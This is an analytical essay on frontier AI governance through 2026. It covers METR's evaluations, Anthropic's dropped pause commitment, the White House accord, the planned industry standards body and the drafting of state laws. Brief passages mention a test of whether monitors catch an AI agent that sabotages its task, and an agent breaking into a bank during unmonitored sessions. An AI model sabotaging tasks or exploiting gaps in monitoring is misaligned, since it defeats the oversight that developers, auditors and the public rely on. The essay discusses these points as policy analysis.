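| Exceptions | Model wording for an "escape clause" | Whether to include one, and when to rewrite the policy |

Painter's account of the questions companies asked METR shows why the companies kept control of the details. They asked whether tests measured danger beyond what a person could already do with Google, and whether the proposed security was commercially viable. Someone at a startup with about 30 employees told him that meeting the security requirements might mean halting research and moving the whole team onto it. METR could explain why the security mattered, but only the company could decide whether to commit the resources.

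RAND, another organisation without a frontier model, influenced the same documents. Painter says that its report on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, strongly influenced many companies' security commitments. The report's numbered security levels gave companies a common way to describe how strong an attacker they were preparing for.

The frameworks also changed what at least one company did. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without something very much like its policy. The work required help from many departments with other priorities, and a published goal gave staff a reason to insist on that help. But he thinks the policy also drew effort towards a few impressive measures against theft, perhaps at the expense of ordinary security.

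GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that frameworks later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. METR is therefore a clear case of an organisation shaping binding rules without a frontier model, which refutes the strong claim that only builders can do so. The evidence for METR's role comes largely from Painter and Karnofsky, who both have an interest in claiming credit. But when Karnofsky gave his account, he had already joined the company that might have claimed the credit itself, and the published dates fit their story.

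The METR case counts less against a weaker form of the seat-at-the-table argument. METR persuaded companies to try its idea before legislators imposed it on the industry, and Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for caring about safety, was the first to publish a policy. Karnofsky has observed that policymakers find it much easier to require something that developers already do. METR was talking to other companies in 2023, so the idea might have spread without Anthropic, but some developer would still have had to go first. An evaluator can influence a law without building frontier models, but in this case it had help from companies that build them.

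### Anthropic withdraws the promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. According to GovAI, the policy's central promise was that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

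Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests were less conclusive than it had hoped. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous and newer models had already overtaken the ones studied. Governments had also turned towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, the higher levels required security that no company could achieve alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that protection against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

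The new policy's main argument is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so one company that pauses alone may only let less careful rivals take the lead. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the latter on its own. It promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it might change, and to grade itself on them. It also promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Some further commitments apply only if it can be confident that competitors are doing the same.

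Karnofsky also gives a reason that a company might have preferred to keep private. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, perhaps for years, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable judgements, but he did not want its risk assessments to depend on people resisting that pressure. This could also be an argument for letting someone else judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. An outside evaluator may worry about losing access, as METR did when it investigated OpenAI, but it would not lose its own business by reporting a dangerous result.

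Many readers objected in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another argued that people had chosen jobs partly because of the promise, and that removing it was a different kind of change from improving a safeguard. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected the policy to change radically, and that he had seen little specific evidence of who had promised what to whom. But he conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone.

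His defence has some support in METR's original proposal, which included an escape clause. A developer could continue past its own limits if rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways to prevent that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But METR also wanted the developer to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic changed its policy before reaching that point. Karnofsky considered waiting but decided against it, because he expected that using the clause in the political climate of 2026 would cause no useful alarm. He may be right about the politics, but METR proposed the public warning in exchange for permission to continue, and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause without having to issue one.

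METR had persuaded Anthropic to promise to pause under certain conditions, but it had no power to stop Anthropic from later withdrawing the promise. By July 2026 Anthropic had issued four more versions of its policy. The requirement to have a framework became law, but the promise to pause, which would have burdened developers most, was only ever voluntary. Karnofsky does not think legislators have come close to requiring a pause under any conditions.

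METR seems to have adapted. Someone at METR, commenting on the same post, described its strategy as finding out how dangerous current systems are, reviewing companies' safeguards and being "boring and neutral and straightforward". The commenter thought this had always been the broad aim, but acknowledged that METR might have emphasized conditional commitments more in the past.

### Whether evaluators speed up AI too

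Critics of evaluation think the third premise creates a problem for METR as well as for Anthropic. METR's best-known result is a graph of what it calls time horizons. METR estimates how long tasks would take a skilled person, finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and plots that length for successive models, which shows an exponential rise. In January 2026, two partners at Sequoia, a prominent venture capital firm, used METR's measurements to argue that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of AI agents on long tasks. If the graph leads investors to put more money into AI, METR is helping to speed up the development of the technology it warns about.

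Developers may also treat METR's line as a target. Critics compare it to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. Chip companies came to plan around that pace, and each invested enough to keep up because it expected its rivals to do the same. A developer whose new model falls below the line could feel similar pressure.

METR's defenders reply that governments need the same information and have fewer other ways to get it. Developers can measure their own models, and investors can ask them for the results. Officials without access to those results would know much less about the pace of progress if METR stopped publishing. Governments also appear to value METR's work, since part of its money comes from public bodies in the UK and the EU. Neither this funding nor the Sequoia article shows that the graph changed a decision by an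 official or an investor.

The graph can have done only limited harm, because METR first published it in March 2025, after developers had built several generations of large language models and investors had begun spending heavily. An evaluator also probably speeds up AI development much less than a company that trains models. In the invented calculation, an evaluator whose publications brought dangerous AI forward by a week would add about 0.025 percentage points of risk, compared with 0.6 points for a developer whose work nobody else would have done. The evaluator would therefore need much less influence over the rules than the developer to offset the risk it added.

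The objection also applies more to some measurements than to others. A graph of how much work an AI agent can do is useful to anyone who wants to sell or buy that work. A test of whether monitoring software would catch an agent that sabotages its task, like the one METR's researcher ran inside Anthropic, is less useful to investors predicting revenue and more useful to officials deciding what a safety rule should require. Some critics of the time-horizon graph make the same distinction and think well of METR's monitoring research.

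## The White House accord and the developers' planned standards body

The conditional promise METR proposed in 2023 took more than two years to influence a statute. In September 2026 the White House obtained safety promises from six companies without a statute. Three of the six, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, were also planning a private body to write safety standards for the industry.

### The text of the accord

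President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The name reflects Trump's order the same day telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signers as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

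The one-page document opens with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes much of the text. The companies then promise four layers of control. The things they promise to monitor include alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

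| Layer | What each company promised | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | How dangerous a model must be before the company has to act |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and fix any problems | How much power the team has over the staff who build the models |
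| External auditor or evaluator | To have an independent outsider assess whether the controls are working as intended | What the outsider may see, and for how long |
| Board committee | To have independent directors oversee the controls, receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed | Whether anyone outside the company will read the reports |

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor.

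For an evaluator, the most important words in the accord are "as intended". Suppose a company sets its monitoring software to check one in every hundred sessions in which an AI agent uses the internet. If an auditor finds that the software does this, the auditor can truthfully report that the control is working as intended, even if an agent broke into a bank during an unchecked session. The auditor may think the control is far too weak, but the accord does not oblige the company to ask for that opinion. METR's Frontier Risk Report answered the harder question of how much damage the companies' agents could do despite the controls.

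It is also unclear how many companies the accord is meant to cover. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that the text refers to companies "training and deploying" frontier models. Few companies train such models, but many deploy them in their own products. Only six companies signed the accord.

Under the accord, the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord states that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" in law, which Crowell & Moring reads as stopping short of supporting immediate legislation. Congress was already considering the FRONTIER Act, which shares many of the accord's principles, including outside evaluation.

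If Congress codified "these steps", it would start from a text that six companies had already accepted. A company opposed to a stricter bill could argue that the president had endorsed the four layers as sufficient. But the clause could also make it harder for the companies to resist legislation. The signers called the controls and audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", and a senator could quote those words to any signer that later opposed making outside audits compulsory.

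### Who took part

Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip company AMD, and two executives from the software company Palantir attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord. House Speaker Mike Johnson also attended. Hindustan Times names no evaluator among the guests, and press coverage doesn't identify who drafted the text. The companies could have written it, accepted a text written by officials, or negotiated it with officials line by line. There is no public evidence that an evaluator took part in the drafting.

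Trump said he would consult the industry before naming someone to oversee the accord, according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force led by four officials, including Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Trump gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities after working with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Evaluators are not listed by name, though a nonprofit evaluator such as METR could count as a public interest group.

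WBOI noted that some of the accord's measures were things the companies already did or had promised to do. But the promise of an external audit went further than SB 53, which does not require one. The accord probably means more work for evaluators, but it does not give them a say in what that work should be.

### The December deadlines

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when members of the administration's task force met representatives of all six companies. The White House then announced the following dates, as CNA (2026) reported:

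- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls in place, and each "will aim to have" its board committee meet to review compliance.

The White House statement, as CNA reported it, did not name anyone to write or approve the minimum standards. The accord leaves standards to the companies' own regular meetings, so the companies will presumably decide what the minimum is unless the task force steps in. It is unclear whether all six will share one set of standards, as the word "minimum" suggests, or each company could write its own, as "internal" suggests. If the six have to agree, the company that wants the weakest standards can block anything stricter. A company that writes its own could describe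 its current practice and call that the minimum.

The order of the dates may also cause trouble, because the companies have to hire an auditor a month before they need the standards the auditor will presumably check. An auditor hired early could help write better standards, but it would then be judging its own work. An auditor hired on the last permitted day would have about 20 working days before the end of January. That is barely the time AEF-1 suggests for one evaluation, and the auditor would also have to learn how the company works. There may therefore be little outside evidence for the first board reviews.

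### How the brokers' regulator works

The companies' plan for a standards body borrows from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules on how brokers must treat their customers, inspects firms, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. Federal law generally requires firms that trade securities for the public to join.

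The firms fund FINRA through fees, which depend partly on their revenue and trading, and through fines. FINRA's by-laws require its board to have more "public" members, who must not have significant business ties to brokers, than industry members. Firms elect some of the industry members, and separate seats for small, medium and large firms prevent the largest from filling them all.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. FINRA must file proposed rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can block them. The SEC can also add to, change or delete FINRA's rules on its own initiative. A firm that FINRA has punished can appeal to the SEC, which may reduce or cancel the penalty. In serious cases the SEC can remove FINRA's directors or withdraw its registration.

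If an AI body on this model decided to give outside testers five days for the hacking test in the earlier example, evaluators could object during the public comment period. The supervising agency could then reject the rule or order the body to allow 20 days. Without a supervising agency, the evaluators could appeal only to the body itself, and so, in effect, to the companies that set it up.

### Hassabis's proposal and the companies' plan

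Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google's AI work, proposed an AI version of FINRA on 14 July 2026. He argued that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, was "probably only a few short years away" and that the world wasn't ready. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, his proposed body would be led by the United States, examine frontier models before release and be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if they became too dangerous.

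Hassabis expected the industry to provide most of the standards body's funding. Testing at this scale needs expensive computing and people whom developers would otherwise hire, and he argued that the body would have to pay for both. He stepped down from running Google's AI work in August but remains chair of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

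OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of his idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) described a plan for a body without government oversight, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Most of the details come from unnamed people familiar with the plan.

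| Point | Hassabis, July 2026 | Standards Authority, as reported in September 2026 | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | FINRA | FINRA | No |
| Government oversight | Federal oversight | None | Yes |
| Tests before release | The body tests the most powerful models | The body sets standards and supports outside testers, and may or may not test models itself | Possibly |
| Power to compel | Voluntary reviews at first, which could become a condition of selling a model | Not set out | Unclear |
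| Slowing the industry | The body could coordinate a slowdown | Not among the reported tasks | Yes, on what is known |
| Funding | Mostly from the industry | No detailed plan reported | Unclear |

Oversight is the most important difference between the planned authority and FINRA, because the SEC's powers over FINRA are much of what distinguishes it from a trade association. Developers would also have no legal duty to join the authority, whereas FINRA's power over brokers comes from such a duty. In both respects the authority would be closer to the Frontier Model Forum, a safety group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had already founded. However, it would do more than publish advice, as its planned tasks include certifying outside auditors and writing rules for reporting safety incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier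 AI*.

Certifying auditors could give the authority considerable influence over evaluators. If it refused to certify an evaluator that had published unfavorable findings, a company choosing an auditor under the White House accord would have a defensible reason to hire someone else. But if it certified only competent auditors with no ties to developers, it could make lenient auditors harder to hire. The result would depend on who ran the authority, and its membership rules were still undecided in September.

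Beth Barnes, the founder of the evaluator METR, was on a list of possible scientific advisers to the planned standards body, along with Paul Christiano, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's report. Possible leaders included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump administration on AI. The organisers had not yet approached some of the people on the list, so the list is only weak evidence of what evaluators would be allowed to do. If Barnes accepted a role, METR would face new questions about its independence from the developers it tests.

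The authority would also decide which models count as frontier models and so need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, were not expected to be covered at first, but their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough. Some people in the industry worried that the standards could then keep out competitors who had no part in writing them. According to 李, another person, who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, doubted that a new body would solve much, because companies and officials sometimes set one up mainly to answer public worry.

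The three companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Reports differ on how firm the plan was. The Straits Times said the companies were "exploring" the idea, while The Information said they were pressing ahead. Neither reported that the authority had started work, and there was no clear evidence of a launch by early December 2026.

### How the plan lost its government supervisor

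The companies originally wanted federal oversight. The White House considered a regulator run jointly by government and industry, and officials drafted an executive order to create it. According to 李, the draft stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed new AI regulation. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved. Stan says the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both explanations could be true, since officials who already disliked the order could have cited the two executives' objections against it.

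This episode fits poorly with the claim that speed gives developers influence. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had some of the most capable models in the world, and they did not get the supervised body they wanted. Nvidia and Meta, two of the richest companies in the industry, opposed new regulation, and the order stalled. Nvidia mainly designs chips, and Meta was late to frontier models. Their success is better explained by their wealth, or by Nvidia's importance as a supplier, than by a lead in models. It could also simply reflect that stopping a new rule is easier than getting one adopted.

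The three leading developers lost the argument over the order, but they may have ended up with more control over the standards. A supervised body would have had to submit its rules to officials, whereas the White House left the companies to write the first draft.

### The antitrust dispute

Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors. If three developers share a method for testing whether a model can hack into a bank, their customers lose little and may gain. But if they agree to delay their next models by six months, customers have to wait for better products, and a court might find that the agreement illegally limits competition, even if the companies' motive was safety.

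Amodei raised the antitrust problem on 12 September, when he called for the industry to slow down. He wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver to discuss it. Some antitrust experts agreed that existing law allows some cooperation against catastrophic risks, and several cited an official statement that competitors may share information about cybersecurity. The Indian Express article *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported all three positions.

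Lehane and Amodei may have disagreed less than it appears, because agreeing to release models more slowly is much riskier under antitrust law than comparing safety tests. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Speaking personally on 15 September, FTC chairman Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. In his view, such companies want barriers against new competitors. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that he warned this could be seen as "moat digging", meaning keeping rivals out of a company's market.

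Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere competes with them, so Gomez has a commercial reason to object, but his argument does not depend on the leading developers' motives. A hypothetical testing rule that cost every developer $20 million a year would be a minor expense for Google but could ruin a small company. If Google helped write the rule, it would have little reason to look for a cheaper test that worked as well.

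The argument that safety rules could shut out competitors applies to some of the plans more than others. The accord puts no duties on companies that have not signed it, so by itself it can hardly keep out a new competitor. Hassabis's proposal could do so if companies needed the body's approval to sell a model. The Standards Authority would fall in between, since large customers might insist on its approval even if no law required it. In principle, federal supervision could reduce this danger, because an official could strike out a rule that burdened small companies without making anyone safer. Companies that asked for supervision were therefore asking for a limit on their own ability to exclude rivals, though a weak or friendly supervisor might not enforce it.

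The administration has not resolved this tension. Ferguson now helps lead the task force that works with the accord's signers, and the accord has these competitors meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring notes that the president's signature does not exempt those meetings from antitrust law, and that private plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. If these suits make the companies' lawyers cautious, the standards may be vaguer than their safety staff would like.

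### Whose preferences the accord reflects

The best argument for letting the companies go first is that they can act while Congress does not. The companies are supposed to have auditors and minimum standards in place four months after signing the accord, which would be very fast for a federal regulation. They also employ many of the people who know how to monitor a frontier model. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, said the accord balances regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety.

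The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that developers' expertise should inform federal rules. But its paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them", and points out that developers have retreated from earlier safety commitments over the past year. Narayanan's colleague Robin Jia also doubted that the country should put "so much faith in self-policing", citing the recent hacking incidents.

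Neither side can point to results yet, because the December deadlines are still to come. The precedent is mixed. Several leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden in 2023, but Crowell & Moring observes that concern about safety had grown by 2026 and helped prompt a wave of state laws. Most of the measures in the accord are things some of the companies already do, so it is easy to keep and unlikely to change much at the most careful companies. It could change more at a company with weak internal controls, if the external auditor is good.

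If the leading developers had simply dictated the accord, it should resemble what they had asked for in public. It doesn't. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised what three of their leaders wanted in July:

- Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model's release from its first day.
- Hassabis wanted a federally overseen standards body whose reviews could become compulsory.
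- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum led by the United States, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to certify countries, companies and safety standards.

The accord provides for none of these. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had also each published a blueprint for federal legislation by August, according to ARI (2026), but the accord says only that legislation may make sense over time. At the signing, Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

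A company's public requests are imperfect evidence of what it wants, because Wei and colleagues reported a gap between companies' public and private support for regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a research organisation, found that OpenAI's proposal described preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, in far more detail than the tests, danger thresholds and assessors needed for the system to work. A company might therefore ask for a federal law mainly to get rid of stricter state laws. But the accord did not give OpenAI preemption either, because a voluntary agreement cannot override a state statute.

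Trump's views may explain the accord's weakness better than any company's lobbying. He had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and on the day he signed he praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". But ARI reported in August that his administration was regularly blocking the release of frontier models on criteria it had not specified. A developer could end up with fewer written rules than it had requested and still need officials' goodwill to sell its next model.

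## How US state frontier AI laws were drafted and amended

The six companies' accord was published only in its final form, so the public cannot see which words a company asked for. The public can see more of how state laws were drafted, because legislatures publish successive versions of a bill and committee reports on it, and companies' letters to legislators often become public. Many groups can make the same request, so the best evidence that a letter led to a change is an explanation from whoever changed the text.

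### Anthropic's letter on SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, three advocacy groups that do not build frontier models. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that promote it and often help to write it.

According to a later analysis by a California Assembly committee, the bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a frontier model, keep the ability to shut the model down, and submit to outside audits. It would also have created a state agency to oversee developers and prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

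Anthropic objected most to what it called "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to sue a company over weak precautions even if its model had hurt nobody. In a letter of 23 July to the committee about to consider the bill, Anthropic (2024) proposed that the state could act before any harm only if a developer had no safety protocol, ignored its protocol or made false statements about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. The July text might have let California sue straight away over, for example, a protocol with no test for whether a model could hack into a bank. Under Anthropic's proposal, the missing test would have mattered only if the model later caused a disaster, when a court could have counted the weak protocol against the company in deciding whether it had taken reasonable care.

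The company argued largely from its experience developing AI. Its leaders had spent months on its safety policy, yet the first product launch under that policy still revealed many ambiguities. It also complained that the proposed agency, the Frontier Model Division, would lack "firsthand experience developing frontier models". The company thus used its position as a frontier developer to argue that the state should write fewer rules. An evaluator could have described how hard the tests were, but not the experience of launching a product under such a policy.

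Anthropic promised to support the bill if legislators made all the changes it proposed, but they made only some of them. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version it had suggested. Legislators had dropped the Frontier Model Division and greatly narrowed pre-harm enforcement. But they kept identity checks on large customers of cloud computing companies, which Anthropic thought duplicated federal rules. They also kept a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, and broader protections for whistleblowers, than the company wanted.

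The amended bill also kept outside audits. In its July letter, Anthropic had not asked legislators to remove them, but in its August letter it raised concerns about how they would work. Developers would have had to undergo audits but not to follow the auditors' recommendations, and a state agency could set binding requirements for the auditors. Because the auditors would check compliance with the whole bill, including its language on reasonable care, Anthropic feared that audits might bring back some of the pre-harm enforcement it had opposed. It also thought audits could work well if the state ran them well. The Attorney General kept the power to seek a court order before any harm occurred, which Anthropic called a possible route to overreach.

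There is good evidence that Anthropic's letter caused at least some of the changes. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) quotes Wiener, the bill's author, as saying that he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and addressed the main concerns of "Anthropic and many others in the industry", so Anthropic should share the credit. The Los Angeles Times (2024) also reported that the amendments took account of Anthropic's concerns. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) objected to the bill too, but they wrote to Newsom on 15 August, just before the state committee passed the amended version, so they are unlikely to have prompted the amendments unless they had raised the same points earlier.

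After the compromise, Anthropic thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain, while 165 companies and organisations had registered their opposition. A leading developer had been able to get the bill rewritten, but its qualified support was not enough to get it signed, and Newsom vetoed it in September. He wrote that safety protocols were necessary but that rules should rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections.

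### The governor's working group and the July draft

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs an AI institute at Stanford; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Cuéllar, who later joined Anthropic. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summed up their approach as "trust but verify". It recommended greater transparency and assessment by third parties, but did not endorse a particular bill.

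Senator Scott Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, to protect whistleblowers and create a public computing cluster. In July 2025 he expanded it to cover safety protocols and incident reports. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, described the new duties as turning developers' voluntary commitments into law. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, along with the Secure AI Project.

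On 16 July, an Assembly committee, citing the working group, amended the bill to require annual third-party audits. Auditors would have checked whether a developer followed its own protocol. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee approved the bill despite renewed objections from technology companies. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that developers would be "defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to follow them.

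The July draft would have helped evaluators in other ways too. A developer would have had to publish:

- how much time and access it gave outside testers before release
- whether those testers were independent
- what limits it put on their work, or on what they could tell the public or officials.

If the draft had become law, a developer that gave an evaluator four days with a new model would have had to disclose that fact. The draft also restricted contracts that could stop an organisation hired to assess catastrophic risk from taking information to the Attorney General. An evaluator might then have been able to give the state details that a developer had kept out of a published report.

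Neither provision survived in that form. The final law requires a summary of how far third-party evaluators were involved, but doesn't mention how much time they had, their independence or their freedom to publish. It protects only employees who work on serious safety risks, which leaves out contractors and outside organisations.

### How the audit clause disappeared

Legislators weakened SB 53 on 29 August and again on 5 September, after talks that involved the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener's staff who had made individual edits and why. A spokesperson said they were "unable to answer these questions". Wiener said he could not remember many of the details.

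The California Assembly committee's analysis of 11 September lists the removal of the audit duty among changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it.

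Pressure from industry therefore probably caused the deletion, but the committee does not say which group wanted each cut. Newsom's office may also have influenced the decision. Newsom had vetoed one AI safety bill, so Wiener had good reason to remove anything that might provoke another veto.

Anthropic's part in Wiener's decision to drop the audits from SB 53 is unclear. The company supported the bill and gave his office technical assistance, so it had a chance to suggest wording, but that is not evidence that it asked for the change. In its letter to Newsom a year earlier, Anthropic had named third-party auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable.

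Evaluators are even harder to find in the record. Neither the committee's synopsis nor San Francisco Public Press names one among the participants, though the "safety experts" may have included some. Evaluators knew from experience how the terms of access limited their work, so they could have made a strong case for publishing those terms, but any such attempt was unsuccessful.

Deleting the audit requirement probably mattered less in the short term than it seems. No audits would have happened before 2030, and some people who wanted stricter rules disliked that date because legislators might have considered the question settled until then. Auditors would also have checked each developer only against its own protocol, so a developer with an undemanding protocol could have passed easily. The White House accord had the same weakness.

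Other late changes reduced what the state would learn between audits. Under the July draft, developers had to report any theft of model weights. After 5 September, they had to report a theft only if it led to death or injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project explained that thieves who have the weights can remove a model's safeguards.

The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the annual revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million. The higher threshold helped smaller developers but not the five Bay Area companies that San Francisco Public Press identified as covered: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

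One change made the bill stricter. The July draft defined a catastrophe partly as an event that killed or seriously injured more than 100 people, and the final text lowered the number to 50. Bauer-Kahan had told Wiener at a hearing that 100 seemed like a lot, though Wiener's communications director said only that they "had to pick a number."

### A law close to Anthropic's earlier request

The final SB 53 resembles Anthropic's July 2024 letter more closely than SB 1047 did. Anthropic wanted developers to decide what their safety protocols contained, and the state to enforce little beyond publication, compliance and honesty. It asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents, and for contractors to be removed from the whistleblower protections. It also suggested that companies publish redacted protocols and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 includes all of this and creates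 no new regulator.

This order of events is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the 2024 letter determined the 2025 law. Trade associations also wanted lighter rules, the working group had emphasised transparency, and Newsom had shown he would veto a bill he disliked. The 15-day deadline was already in the July 2025 draft, before the late negotiations began. Anthropic may have influenced that draft through its earlier dealings with Wiener, or Wiener may have copied what seemed likely to pass.

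SB 53 also left out a rule Anthropic had considered essential, under which weak protocols would increase a developer's liability after a catastrophe. In August 2024 Anthropic warned that, with transparency alone, companies could adopt very weak practices and face only public disapproval. The committee's summary of SB 53 contains no such liability rule, but Anthropic still supported the law.

Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic then demonstrated the problem. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, while its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Gallagher says the framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and she concludes that Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. A company may have innocent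 reasons to keep a legal document short, since a careless promise could expose it to a fine. Either way, officials enforcing SB 53 can hold Anthropic only to the less detailed framework.

### New York's RAISE Act

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in 2025. It was stricter than SB 53 in several respects. Officials could read most of what a company had redacted from its safety plan, and repeat offences could bring fines of up to $30 million. The legislature's text would also have barred companies from releasing unsafe models.

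New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's whole text with wording almost identical to California's law, SB 53. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that she at first treated this proposal as her best offer. She signed the act in December 2025, after she and lawmakers agreed to rewrite it the following year based on SB 53, with some stricter provisions.

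The legislators won back a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, compared with the 15 days allowed by California's law and Hochul's proposal. Companies must also report incidents that they reasonably believe have happened. The final agreement created a new state office with broader authority over AI than California had given any agency. New York also requires a developer's framework to explain in detail how the developer will "handle" a risk, whereas California's wording asks how the developer "approaches" it. New York's wording makes it harder to comply with a statement of general principles.

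The agreed text dropped the ban on releasing unsafe models and requires developers only to provide a warning as part of their safety plans. It also replaced the legislators' definition of a covered company, which was based on the cost of computing power, with one based on revenue. The legislators' definition could have covered a startup with $2 billion from investors and no sales if it trained an expensive enough model, but a revenue test would exempt that startup and might also exempt some Chinese developers.

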